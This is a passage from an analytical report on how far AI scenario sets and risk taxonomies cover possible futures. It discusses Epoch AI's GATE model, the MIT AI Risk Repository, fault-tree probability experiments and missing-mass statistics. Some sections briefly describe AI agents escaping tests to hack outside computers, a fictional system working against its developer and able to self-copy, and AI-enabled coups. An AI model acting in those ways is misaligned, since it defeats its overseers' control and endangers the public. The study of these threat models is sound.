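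Ross's method separates outcomes that appear only when the table varies from those that a passing shock can cause. A single fixed table would have hidden the first kind. But the method still draws scores for a fixed list of variables, so if the table has no row for war, there are no scores for war to vary.

### What one AI growth model can produce

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation could change the world economy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lets anyone run the model on its website. GATE has three linked parts. Money invested in chips and research increases *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that make up human work. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

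Users can change dozens of inputs or choose ready-made sets of low, middle and high values. Population growth can be set anywhere between −1% and 2% a year, and the efficiency limit for computer chips can vary by a factor of 10,000. Epoch AI writes that testing plausible inputs cannot fully address the simplifications in the model's structure. The table lists some of those simplifications and their consequences.

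| What users can vary | What the structure fixes | What no run can produce |
|---|---|---|
| The compute that full automation needs, and how gradually automation arrives | Enough compute automates every task | Automation that stops for good at 60% of tasks, however much compute there is |
| The returns to research on chips and software | AI does not speed up research in other fields | A surge in productivity from AI-made discoveries in medicine or materials |
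| How easily more work on one task makes up for less on another | Tasks always hold one another back to some degree | Unlimited output from automating only some tasks |
| Whether displaced workers all move to other tasks or all leave work for good | The list of tasks never changes | New occupations for people, or years of retraining |
| How much society values the future and avoids risk | One planner makes every investment for the general good | A race between companies, or a company that holds back its best system |

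The first row applies even when users switch on the option for uncertainty about automation, which makes the planner give some probability to curves that level off before full automation. This can make the planner invest more cautiously and so delay automation, but the true curve always reaches 100%. Epoch AI chose this because it was mainly interested in the economic effects of reaching full automation. A run can still fall short of 100% if the economy never accumulates enough compute, but no run can show a world in which some tasks stay out of reach at any level of compute. Sampling every belief the planner might hold changes how likely the planner thinks such a world is, but never simulates one.

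Epoch AI's model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up research in general, because including it would make the model hard to solve. Under many settings, growth would be so fast that future consumption would have no limit, and the method that finds the planner's best choice would struggle. Epoch AI says that this omission may make its estimates too conservative, but that leaving out the supply of training data may make them too optimistic about the speed of automation. A user therefore cannot correct for the omissions by shifting all the results in one direction.

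Users can imitate some missing mechanisms with the existing inputs. To represent a shortage of training data, they could raise the amount of compute that automation requires, and the growth curve might look about right. But a policy of producing more data would have no effect in that run, because the model has no variable for training data. The run could match the future on the outputs the model tracks and still mislead anyone testing that policy.

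Even when an input is in the model, what counts as sampling it evenly depends on how the modeller expresses it. Stainforth and colleagues found this in climate models, where a modeller can describe the same ice by how fast it falls through a cloud or by how long it stays there. Each number is the inverse of the other, and sampling one evenly gives completely different results from sampling the other evenly.

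The third row of the table shows a similar case in GATE. Its substitution parameter, ρ, runs from −5, where tasks hold one another back severely, to −0.2, where they hardly do. Epoch AI illustrates it with a world in which AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of all tasks. Output then rises by a factor of 1.5 to the power −1/ρ, which is 2.25 if ρ is −0.5 and runs from 1.08 to 7.6 over the permitted range. Economists often describe the same property by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which here runs from one sixth to five sixths. If an analyst samples ρ evenly, output rises by more than half in one sixth of the runs. If the analyst keeps the same equations and limits but samples the elasticity evenly, output rises that much in half of the runs.

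GATE's main outputs are the size of the largest training run, the share of tasks that AI can do, the efficiency of chips and software, and economic quantities such as growth and investment. These describe pace, but not control or reliability, the other two variables in the AI example. Ten thousand runs could fill every cell of a grid built from growth, investment and automation without showing whether control is concentrated or whether the systems are reliable.

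Comparing GATE with similar models would leave some of these gaps in place. Epoch AI notes that models in which growth comes only from accumulating capital and compute often predict that growth will level off after full automation. If five such models make this prediction, it may be because they share that assumption. Epoch AI wants to add AI-driven invention in other fields to GATE, partly to see whether the prediction still holds.

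The same caution applies to forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal, but they say all the methods have significant limitations. The methods are probably not fully independent, because experts and traders can read the models' forecasts and follow the same news about computing power.

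Sarma and colleagues also cite a survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions may explain part of that gap, but respondents seem to expect a long delay between AI being able to do a job and AI being used to do it. Rules that keep AI out of jobs such as judge or lawyer could cause some of that delay, and Epoch AI lists such rules among the things that GATE leaves out.

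According to Sarma and colleagues, influential models of AI timelines and of the speed of "takeoff", a period of rapid growth in AI capabilities, lack independent validation. They recommend that outsiders attack the models' core assumptions and compare predictions with events as evidence comes in. (Language models wrote most of the study's text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) By attacking the assumptions, critics can expose a structural limit before the event, which no number of extra runs would do, but only if they think of a mechanism the modellers missed.

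Researchers would have to wait a long time to compare GATE's results with the actual automation of all work. GATE uses a planner instead of markets, so it produces no wages or interest rates. Epoch AI suggests a version with competing firms, which would produce both. Because market prices reflect what people expect, researchers could check some of its results against real prices long before automation is complete.

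## Which kinds of AI future were added to the lists late?

Critics of an AI forecast can point out a missing mechanism only after somebody has thought of it. Lists of AI risks are dated, so we can see roughly when researchers gave a kind of future its own entry and what earlier lists had in its place. Sometimes the idea was new, but more often somebody had mentioned it years earlier and few others had repeated it.

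The field is so young that "late" means a few years at most. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore new computing technologies. AI was the main subject of 21 papers, and 20 of those appeared in 2022 or later.

### A catalogue of 74 lists

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the largest collection of such lists, a public database called the AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built it. By the March 2026 edition, they had extracted 1,725 entries from 74 documents that classify AI risks. They sort the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "false or misleading information" and "governance failure".

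The share of subdomains that a document mentions is a coverage score that counts subdomains instead of cells. The average document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains, and individual documents mention between 1 and 20. Slattery, quoted by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), worries that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews may "develop collective blind spots".

Someone also had to choose the 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues started from a much-cited 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others, which had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The team coded entries from the other documents with these areas, added or changed categories for entries that did not fit, and repeated the process.

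The entries that most often failed to fit were about the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition between developers or weak governance. Safety and failures became a seventh domain, which includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. It is now the most common domain, with 26% of the entries, and 78% of the documents mention it. The 2022 taxonomy, one of the field's most cited lists, had no area for it. That was reasonable for a list about language models, but a planner who used it as a general list of AI risks would have had no area for those risks either. The 2022 taxonomy covers 13 of the 24 subdomains. A taxonomy that Weidinger and others published a year later covers 15, and one of the two it adds is AI that pursues its own goals.

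Coding other people's lists can reveal a missing state only if at least one of those lists contains it. Slattery and colleagues also excluded non-English documents and documents about a single category of risk. The second rule makes sense because they wanted broad classifications, but a paper that describes one neglected kind of future at length is often about a single category of risk. Such a future may enter the catalogue only after a broader list includes it.

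The scores are also less exact than they look. One person coded each entry, discussing it with the team when necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

### Trouble between AI systems

In August 2024 the repository had 23 subdomains. *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) quotes Slattery as saying that the average framework mentioned 34% of them and the most comprehensive one 70%. The team later added a 24th subdomain, "multi-agent risks", for harm that arises when AI systems interact with one another.

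The fullest account of these risks is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues from February 2025. It distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. They can miscoordinate, getting in one another's way despite sharing a goal. They can also come into conflict, or collude when people want them to compete. The report names seven factors that make such failures more likely, including unequal information and small disturbances that spread through a network.

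Slattery and colleagues repeat one of the report's examples, in which driving systems trained on American customs for making way for an ambulance shared a road with systems trained on Indian customs. Although all the systems had the goal of clearing a path, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of the scenarios.

In the AI example, each of these cars would count as reliable, even though the ambulance can't get through. A coder would group this future with futures in which everything works, at any pace of progress and under either kind of control. So that list has no variable for whether systems mostly work alone or constantly deal with one another.

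The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), a forum post announcing the work on multi-agent risks, calls these risks "novel and under-appreciated". "Under-appreciated" holds up better than "novel", because five documents in the repository cover multi-agent risks, and two of them, by Gipiškis et al. and Anwar et al., date from 2024. The post also notes that groups of AI agents were already trading valuable assets and recommending actions to military commanders. It presents the work as a reason to extend safety research beyond single systems. Researchers had mostly studied AI systems one at a time, and their lists described them that way.

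Adding multi-agent risks as a subdomain changed the scores of documents whose text had stayed the same. The 70% that Slattery gave in 2024 matches the share for a work on AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and others. That work covers 16 subdomains, none of them multi-agent risks, so its share is 16 of 23 (70%) without the new subdomain and 16 of 24 (67%) with it. The table adds four other documents, listed by first author (Gipiškis, G'sell, Uuk and Hammond). The Gipiškis list is the most comprehensive in the current edition. The comparison for these four assumes that their codes for the original 23 subdomains would have been the same under the old list.

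| Document | Covers multi-agent risks? | Share of 23 subdomains | Share of 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipiškis (2024) | Yes | 19 (83%) | 20 (83%) |
| G'sell (2024) | No | 18 (78%) | 18 (75%) |
| Uuk (2025) | Yes | 17 (74%) | 18 (75%) |
| Gabriel (2024) | No | 16 (70%) | 16 (67%) |
| Hammond (2025) | Yes | 0 (0%) | 1 (4%) |

The changes are small because they come from only one of 24 subdomains, but they turn G'sell's lead over Uuk into a tie. The last row matters more, because a long report with three kinds of failure and seven contributing factors gets zero on the old list and nearly the lowest possible score on the new one.

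The score of zero is partly due to the assumption. Slattery and colleagues put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. With only 23 subdomains, they might have put collusion under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" and some of the conflicts under "competitive dynamics", which would have given the report a score of two or three. But the scores would not have shown that the danger came from the interaction, which is the point of the report.

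### What the catalogue's growth shows

The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository drew more than 700 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT CSAIL. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the December 2025 update added nine documents and about 200 new risk categories. The March 2026 edition has 1,725 risks from 74 documents, but only one more subdomain than the first version.

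This pattern may mean that the list is nearly complete, but broad subdomains would also produce it, because an entry that loosely fits an existing subdomain doesn't require a new one. "Governance failure", for example, can cover almost any scenario in which the law lags behind the technology, however different those scenarios would be for the people living through them.

A kind of future can also appear on one list for years before another includes it. The subdomain "AI welfare and rights" concerns AI systems that might be able to suffer. Of the 72 documents that the team could code, only two mention it, one by Meek and co-authors from 2016 and Uuk's from 2025. A scenario set built from the most frequent entries in the literature would have left it out.

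Official documents seem to lag on the same topics. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, has also examined laws and other governance documents and found that they cover the centralisation of power, multi-agent risks and AI welfare less well than security, privacy and transparency. It suggests that the better-covered risks may be more mature topics or match concepts that regulators already use.

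### Slow loss of control and sudden seizures of power

Three better-known additions concern ways people might lose power permanently. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a co-author of the 2022 taxonomy that the repository started from, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk, meaning risk that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms weaken a society's institutions until the society collapses from a shock it would once have survived.

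Most of those smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment, were already on the lists, but the lists did not record how they combine. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture interactions between risks, or how likely or severe each one is. A scenario set could therefore include a story about each of the repository's 24 subdomains but none in which harms from ten of them affect the same country over twenty years. In this report's terms, Kasirzadeh adds a variable for the path to catastrophe, which stories about a sudden takeover had fixed at "sudden".

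*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes one such slow path in detail. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems become better and cheaper substitutes in all of these roles, these institutions need people less, and people have less leverage over them. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, as each company and ministry adopts AI for ordinary reasons such as keeping up with its rivals.

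Parts of this argument predate its name. The repository has a subdomain called "loss of human agency and autonomy", which 34% of the documents mention, the earliest being Meek's from 2016. Slattery and colleagues cite a 2022 document by Hendrycks and co-authors for the warning that organisations may hand control to AI to stay competitive or cut costs. But the subdomain is listed under human-computer interaction, next to overreliance on chatbots, and much of its description concerns individuals who stop thinking for themselves or let software choose their careers. *Gradual Disempowerment* shifted the idea from personal habits to the foundations of political power and described the eventual loss as permanent.

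The three variables in the AI example would not capture this future either. It can occur whether progress is fast or slow, however many companies and governments own the systems, and even if each system does what its operator asks. A coder needs another variable for how far the main institutions still depend on ordinary people.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster loss in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they could refuse. AI systems that do those people's jobs and obey one person remove that obstacle. The people best placed to try this are heads of government, military commanders and executives of AI companies, rather than the terrorists and criminals in many discussions of misuse.

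Coups, too, fell under an earlier entry, "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits," which appears in 41% of the repository's documents. Slattery and colleagues cite the earliest of these, a 2018 document from the insurer Allianz, for the danger of a totalitarian regime. The entry covers a few companies earning most of the profits from AI, a welfare office denying people access to services, and a dictatorship. The work on coups singles out one of these futures and explains how it could happen.

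In the AI example, the state "concentrated" is too broad. The government in that example runs its tax offices, welfare offices and police with dependable AI systems. If its leader loses an election and the systems help him stay in office, the scenario still counts as fast, concentrated and reliable. Splitting "concentrated" between companies and governments would not help. It would have to be split by whether anyone can remove the leader.

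None of the 74 documents in the repository has Kasirzadeh, Kulveit or Davidson as first author, possibly because the repository excludes works on a single category of risk. Their ideas can still enter through other people's broader lists, as multi-agent risks did.

### Schools, renewable energy and financial technology

A set of AI futures can be well spread and still cover none of this. In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) ask how AI will shape society and the economy in the coming years. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on AI that mentioned both a term such as "ethics", "policy", "regulation" or "economy" and a term such as "trends" or "forecasts". They then sorted the results into six topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together.

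The topics were digital education, molecular medicine, machine learning, renewable energy, financial markets and healthcare. Costa and Aparicio rated all six high in impact, and education, renewable energy and financial technology high in uncertainty too. They made these three the columns of a table and used four futures as the rows: an optimistic future, technological stagnation, a focus on sustainability, and an economic downturn. In the optimistic future, for example, AI gives every pupil personalised lessons and digital finance is stable and secure. In the downturn, budget cuts reduce spending on educational technology.

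If each entry in the table counts as its own state, each of the three columns has four states, and the set contains all 12. Any two futures differ in all three columns, so every distance is 3, the maximum. D is therefore also 3, whatever weight the analyst gives to the smallest distance. No set of four futures could score higher on these measures.

The table has no column for who controls AI systems or whether the systems do what people want. Any of the four rows is compatible with a seizure of power, a slow loss of human influence, or a world of obedient, well-governed AI. Coding the set on pace, control and reliability would leave control and reliability blank.

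Costa and Aparicio name the governance of AI systems as a concern in their literature review and warn that the technology often outpaces the rules for it. The topic is missing from the table, probably because of how the program chooses topics. It finds groups of words that are frequent in the search results, and one group consists of terms such as gene, protein, tumour biology and drugs. This suggests the search returned many papers in which scientists use AI as a tool. Such papers show where people apply AI but are a poor guide to what could go wrong with the systems themselves.

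The paper's simulation narrows the range further. It tracks economic growth, social well-being and technological advancement, and the two inputs that drive them are the levels of digital education and of renewable energy, each between 0 and 1. Financial technology drops out. For the economy, the equation is

E(t) = (E₀ + αA + βR) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀))) + noise

where A is education, R is renewable energy, E₀ is the starting value, α and β measure how much each input contributes, k is the speed of growth and t₀ is the time of fastest growth. With positive constants and fixed inputs, the curve always rises and then levels off. Lower inputs give a lower curve, but apart from the noise it never falls, so the simulation cannot show the economy shrinking in the paper's own downturn scenario. That is a structural limit.

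The set could still help a ministry plan its spending on schools, if the omitted futures would not change how the ministry's options rank. But the set is a weak answer to the question in the paper's introduction, which is about society as a whole.

### An escape during testing and a voluntary pause

Two kinds of event are useful for testing the published lists, because neither resembles the usual story of a finished product that harms its users. In one, AI agents that a developer is still testing break into another organisation's computers. In the other, a developer halts the training of its own models because it doubts that it can control them. Anyone who has read a list can easily pick an event that it handles badly, so it is fairer to check whether the list has a category for such an event than whether its makers predicted one.

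An early list, Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI, covers an agent that breaks out of a test on its own initiative. The taxonomy sorts pathways by when a system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and by the cause (somebody's purpose, somebody's mistake, the environment or the system itself). Of the eight resulting pathways, the escape belongs to the one for systems that become dangerous by themselves before deployment. Slattery and colleagues used this taxonomy as the starting point for a second classification.

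The repository's version of this classification has variables for whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Each variable also has the state "other". An agent that breaks into an outside computer to finish its test would be coded as AI, intentional and before deployment. The variables can therefore express this event, but under 2% of the coded entries have this combination, compared with 18% for deliberate misuse by people after a system's release.

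Before-deployment risks make up 13% of the entries, and after-deployment risks make up 62%. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to the later stage may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. They grant that the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect. They also point out that developers now release, retrain and update models in cycles. If a company tests a new version of a model that customers already use, someone classifying a risk may not know whether to label it as before or after deployment.

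The repository does not cover the pause. It defines a risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence", and a pause may be fortunate. The nearest subdomain, "competitive dynamics", covers developers who rush to release unsafe systems. Yet a company that depends on a supplier's next model would want to know how it would cope if the model never came. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, which is sensible. But a planner who turned the checklist into scenarios would have 24 kinds of risk and no variable for how developers or governments respond to them.

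Some scenario writers allowed for these events. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, based on uncertainties about capability, ownership and constraints, safety, the extent of use, and international relations. An escape during testing would count as a safety failure, and one scenario includes capable, autonomous systems that behave unpredictably. A pause is harder to classify because it could count as a constraint or as a slowdown in capability, and either category would group a developer's own decision with other causes, such as a new law or a technical obstacle.

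*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, deserves more credit on the pause, because its story has two endings that depend on whether a fictional American company pauses. The company finds evidence that its most capable system is working against it. In one ending the company carries on, and in the other it stops using the system and returns to an older, more transparent approach. Earlier in the story, the company's safety team concludes that one of its models could hack into other computers and copy itself if it escaped.

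A reader who wanted to prepare for a pause by a developer would have learned more from these two endings to a single story than from the table with a perfect spread over schools, energy and finance. The two endings cover very few cells, and both assume very fast progress and a race between the United States and China, so any coverage score that included those variables would be low.

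## Can the missing part be estimated?

A planner could use an estimate of the total probability of the omitted futures without knowing what any of them is. If that probability is 2%, tests against the listed scenarios cover nearly everything, but if it is 50%, a plan that does well in every listed scenario is still untested for half of what could happen. An analyst can estimate it by asking people how likely "something else" is, or by counting how often each type of scenario turns up in a collection and inferring how much has yet to appear.

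### A car that fails to start

In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people estimate the share of failures due to causes missing from a list. They used diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree for a car that won't start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, and two other groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

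Students who allowed for the missing branches should have given "other" as much as the full-tree group gave to "other" and the three removed branches combined. The table shows how far short they fell, using figures from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). *Facts vs. Fears* also covers a repeat of the study with car mechanics.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share that would match the full tree |
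|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The two student groups moved only 16% and 28% of the removed probability to "other". Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely.

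The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That description seems harsh because the mechanics moved 41% of the removed probability, though the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

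Some of the rise in "other" may have come from spreading 100 delays over fewer lines rather than from missing causes. An even split over the full tree's seven lines gives each line 14%, and the students gave "other" a little over half of that. An even split over four lines gives each line 25%, and the group of 29 again gave "other" a little over half, so having fewer lines could by itself explain their answer. It can't explain everything, because the group of 26 gave "other" nearly a full even share.

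The last column of the table comes from the judgements of people who saw the full tree, not from data on cars. They may have overrated some causes because those causes appeared in the tree. The groups' answers are inconsistent with each other, but only repair records could show which are more accurate.

### Why "something else" gets too little

Fischhoff and colleagues attributed the result to availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and causes on a removed branch don't come to mind easily. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility, in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). They varied how credible the cover story was and separately recorded the causes people came up with.

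Ambiguity arises when a cause could belong to more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable might put it under "starting system" if the diagram has that branch and under "battery" if it doesn't. Credibility is people's trust in the diagram. They may assume that whoever drew it included the main causes, and infer that anything missing is minor.

Of the three explanations, ambiguity does the least harm, because readers still count a future when they assign it to a neighbouring scenario. If availability is the cause, readers need help thinking of other futures. If credibility is the cause, a set may mislead readers more when a respected institution publishes it, because they have more reason to trust that its list is complete.

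Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the judged probability that A is true rather than B, when exactly one of them is, as

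P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give less support to a description that lumps several possibilities together than they give those possibilities in total when judging each separately. Suppose exactly one of five AI futures will happen, and people give each a support of 1 when they consider it alone. The four alternatives to any one future should then have a combined support of 4, which gives that future a probability of 1/5. If people lump the alternatives together as "one of the others" and give them only half that support, each future gets a probability of 1/3, and the five probabilities add up to 167%.

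Experiments have found such excessive totals many times, among experts as well as laypeople. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged how likely various diagnoses were, using either a short list that ended in "other" or a longer one that broke "other" down. The probabilities added up to more than 100% with both lists, and the excess was larger with the longer one. When people compare only two named possibilities, their answers usually add up to 100%, which suggests that the lumping causes the excess. Naming only unlikely components doesn't always raise an event's judged probability, so illustrating "something else" with a far-fetched example in a questionnaire may do little to correct the bias.

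People also seem to discount the missing part more when the named possibilities are more convincing. Brenner and Koehler describe a study in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. When the text gave more evidence against every suspect, the five probabilities added up to more. Detailed, well-argued scenarios could similarly lead readers to assign less probability to everything else, even though they have learned nothing about it.

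An analyst could correct people's estimates for "something else" with a single multiplier only if people always underestimated it by the same factor. In the car judgements, that factor was 3.3 for the first group of students with a pruned tree, 2.7 for the other and 2.1 for the mechanics. Brenner and Koehler's four experiments also suggest there is no constant factor, because the weight a possibility gets inside a lump depends on both the possibility and the lump. The psychologists who pruned the trees could measure the shortfall because they knew which branches they had removed, but nobody has that information about the future of AI.

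### A survey that listed "other scenarios"

AI researchers faced a similar question in a survey from August 2020, whose organisers published the results in 2021. The survey went to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five named scenarios and "other scenarios". The named ones were:

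- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence, and that later fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, so that people permanently lose some influence over the future
- a war between humans that AI has made possible or worse
- deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war

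"Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for each named scenario. It also had the highest mean, 25%, compared with 15% to 18% for the rest. At first sight, these specialists avoided the mistake that the students and mechanics made, since they gave "other" more than the 17% it would have received in an even split over six options.

However, much of that 20% may be for scenarios that respondents had thought of but the questionnaire didn't list, rather than for unknown unknowns. Some respondents described such scenarios in comments, and most of these had no public write-up. The survey didn't ask for separate figures for these scenarios and for those nobody had thought of. A respondent with a favourite unpublished scenario could have given "other" 40% while being sure that there were no further surprises.

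The named scenarios also overlap. The descriptions excluded some overlaps, such as misuse in a war, but a war in which influence-seeking AI systems end up in control fits two of the options. A respondent could have put that future under either one, or under "other" because it was a mixture. The survey's organisers list problems with mutual exclusivity as one of its limitations.

The definition of the catastrophe was also broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war that a better AI system would have prevented. The organisers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and said they should have made this clear. People who read the definition that way had good reason to raise "other", while those who didn't were answering a narrower question.

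The answers behind the 20% also differed widely. Each scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent. The respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, so they can't be read as one person's distribution. All the figures are conditional on a catastrophe, so they don't measure how much probability a general set of AI scenarios leaves out. Writers have described slow disempowerment and AI-enabled coups in detail since 2020, so some of what was "other" then now has a name.

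There is no sound basis for multiplying the 20% by the car factors, which would give between 41% and 67%, because the organisers didn't prune a longer list and the respondents weren't guessing about familiar machinery. Still, the experiments give a reason to expect that any allowance for futures the respondents hadn't thought of was too small.

### Counting the types that appear once

A statistician might prefer to use the scenarios themselves rather than opinions. Suppose a researcher collects 40 scenarios of advanced AI and sorts them into types. Four common types account for 24 scenarios, another four appear twice each, and eight appear only once. How likely is the next scenario to be of a type that isn't in the collection?

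One way to find out is to set each scenario aside in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 39. For the eight scenarios whose type appears only once, it doesn't. In 8 of 40 trials, then, the scenario set aside would have come as a surprise to someone who had read the rest, which suggests a missing mass of 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

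estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once and n is the number of draws.

The estimate works for independent random draws, for a reason that Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) set out in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. A type with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the expected value of f₁/n:

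the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types

After n − 1 draws, a type is still absent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and an absent type adds p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass after n − 1 draws is therefore the same sum. The estimate is right on average for a sample one draw smaller, and with 40 scenarios the difference is slight.

The method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. A standard large-sample formula gives the variance of the error as (f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n², where f₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. Here the variance is 14.4/1,600, so the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points and a 95% range is roughly 1% to 39%.

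The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate how many types are missing, as opposed to how probable they are. Suppose each rare type would appear λ times on average in a sample of this size. The numbers of rare types that appear zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. The researcher can't observe how many appear zero times (f₀), but can solve for it from the other two:

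f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

With f₁ = 8 and f₂ = 4, the result is 64/8 = 8. The collection has 16 types and is probably missing at least eight more, which would make at least 24 in all.

The estimate is a minimum because the rare types needn't be equally rare. With the exact probabilities for n draws, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[f₀] ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × E[f₁]² / (2E[f₂]), where E means expected value. For 40 draws, the factor (n − 1)/n lowers the estimate from 8 to 7.8. If the rare types differ a lot in probability, there can be many more unseen types than the formula gives, since hundreds of extremely rare types would hardly affect f₁ or f₂.

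### Why the count fails for scenario sets

Both estimates assume that each draw is independent of the others, but people who write scenarios read one another's work. Suppose eight new authors each write a variation on a different one of the eight types that appear only once. The collection now has 48 scenarios, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 12. The estimated missing mass and the estimated number of missing types both fall to zero, even though the new scenarios add no new types and the possible futures have not changed.

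Choosing scenarios for variety causes the opposite error. In the earlier AI example, each scenario in the best-spread set of four has its own cell. If the cells are the types, then each of the four types appears once, and the estimated missing mass is 4/4, or 100%. The same set also covers every pair of states. An analyst could therefore report both full coverage and no coverage from the same four scenarios, because someone chose them to differ instead of drawing them at random.

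Even 40 authors who had never met would be sampling what people like them tend to imagine, not the real future. The estimate would then be of how likely the next author is to produce a new type, which might help an organiser decide whether to invite more authors. But if no author would ever think of some kind of future, that kind contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever its real probability. The biologist's net samples the valley itself, but she would have the same problem as the scenario writers if its holes were larger than some of the butterflies.

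The count also depends on what the researcher treats as a type, so the same 40 scenarios can give an estimated missing mass anywhere from zero to 100%. If five scenarios fall into each of the eight cells for pace, control and reliability, no type appears only once and the estimate is zero. Adding a variable for peace or war leaves it at zero if every scenario assumes peace. With enough variables to give each scenario its own combination, the estimate rises to 100%.

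The catalogue of AI risks in the previous section is a poor basis for this estimate, even though it is much larger than a workshop's set of stories. Its compilers sorted every entry into a short list of subdomains, and many of the underlying documents draw on one another, so a count of rare subdomains would mostly reflect the sorting and the borrowing.

### A limit that better sampling cannot remove

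Suppose someone solved all these problems and could draw futures independently from their true distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that, however large the sample, no method could guarantee a small relative error in estimating the missing mass for every possible distribution. Relative error compares the estimate with the truth as a ratio. If the truth is one in a thousand, an estimate of two in a thousand is off by a factor of two, although the absolute error is only a tenth of a percentage point.

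The proof constructs two distributions that can produce identical samples. In simplified form, the types come in pairs, and each pair is half as likely as the one before it. Within a pair, one type has a quarter of the probability and the other has three quarters. Suppose the sample contains only one member of a certain pair and nothing from any later pair. If that pair has probability u, all the later pairs together also have probability u. The missing mass is 1¾u if the type in the sample is the rarer member of its pair and 1¼u if it is the more common one, a ratio of 7 to 5. Since the sample is the same in both cases, any estimator must give the same estimate for both.

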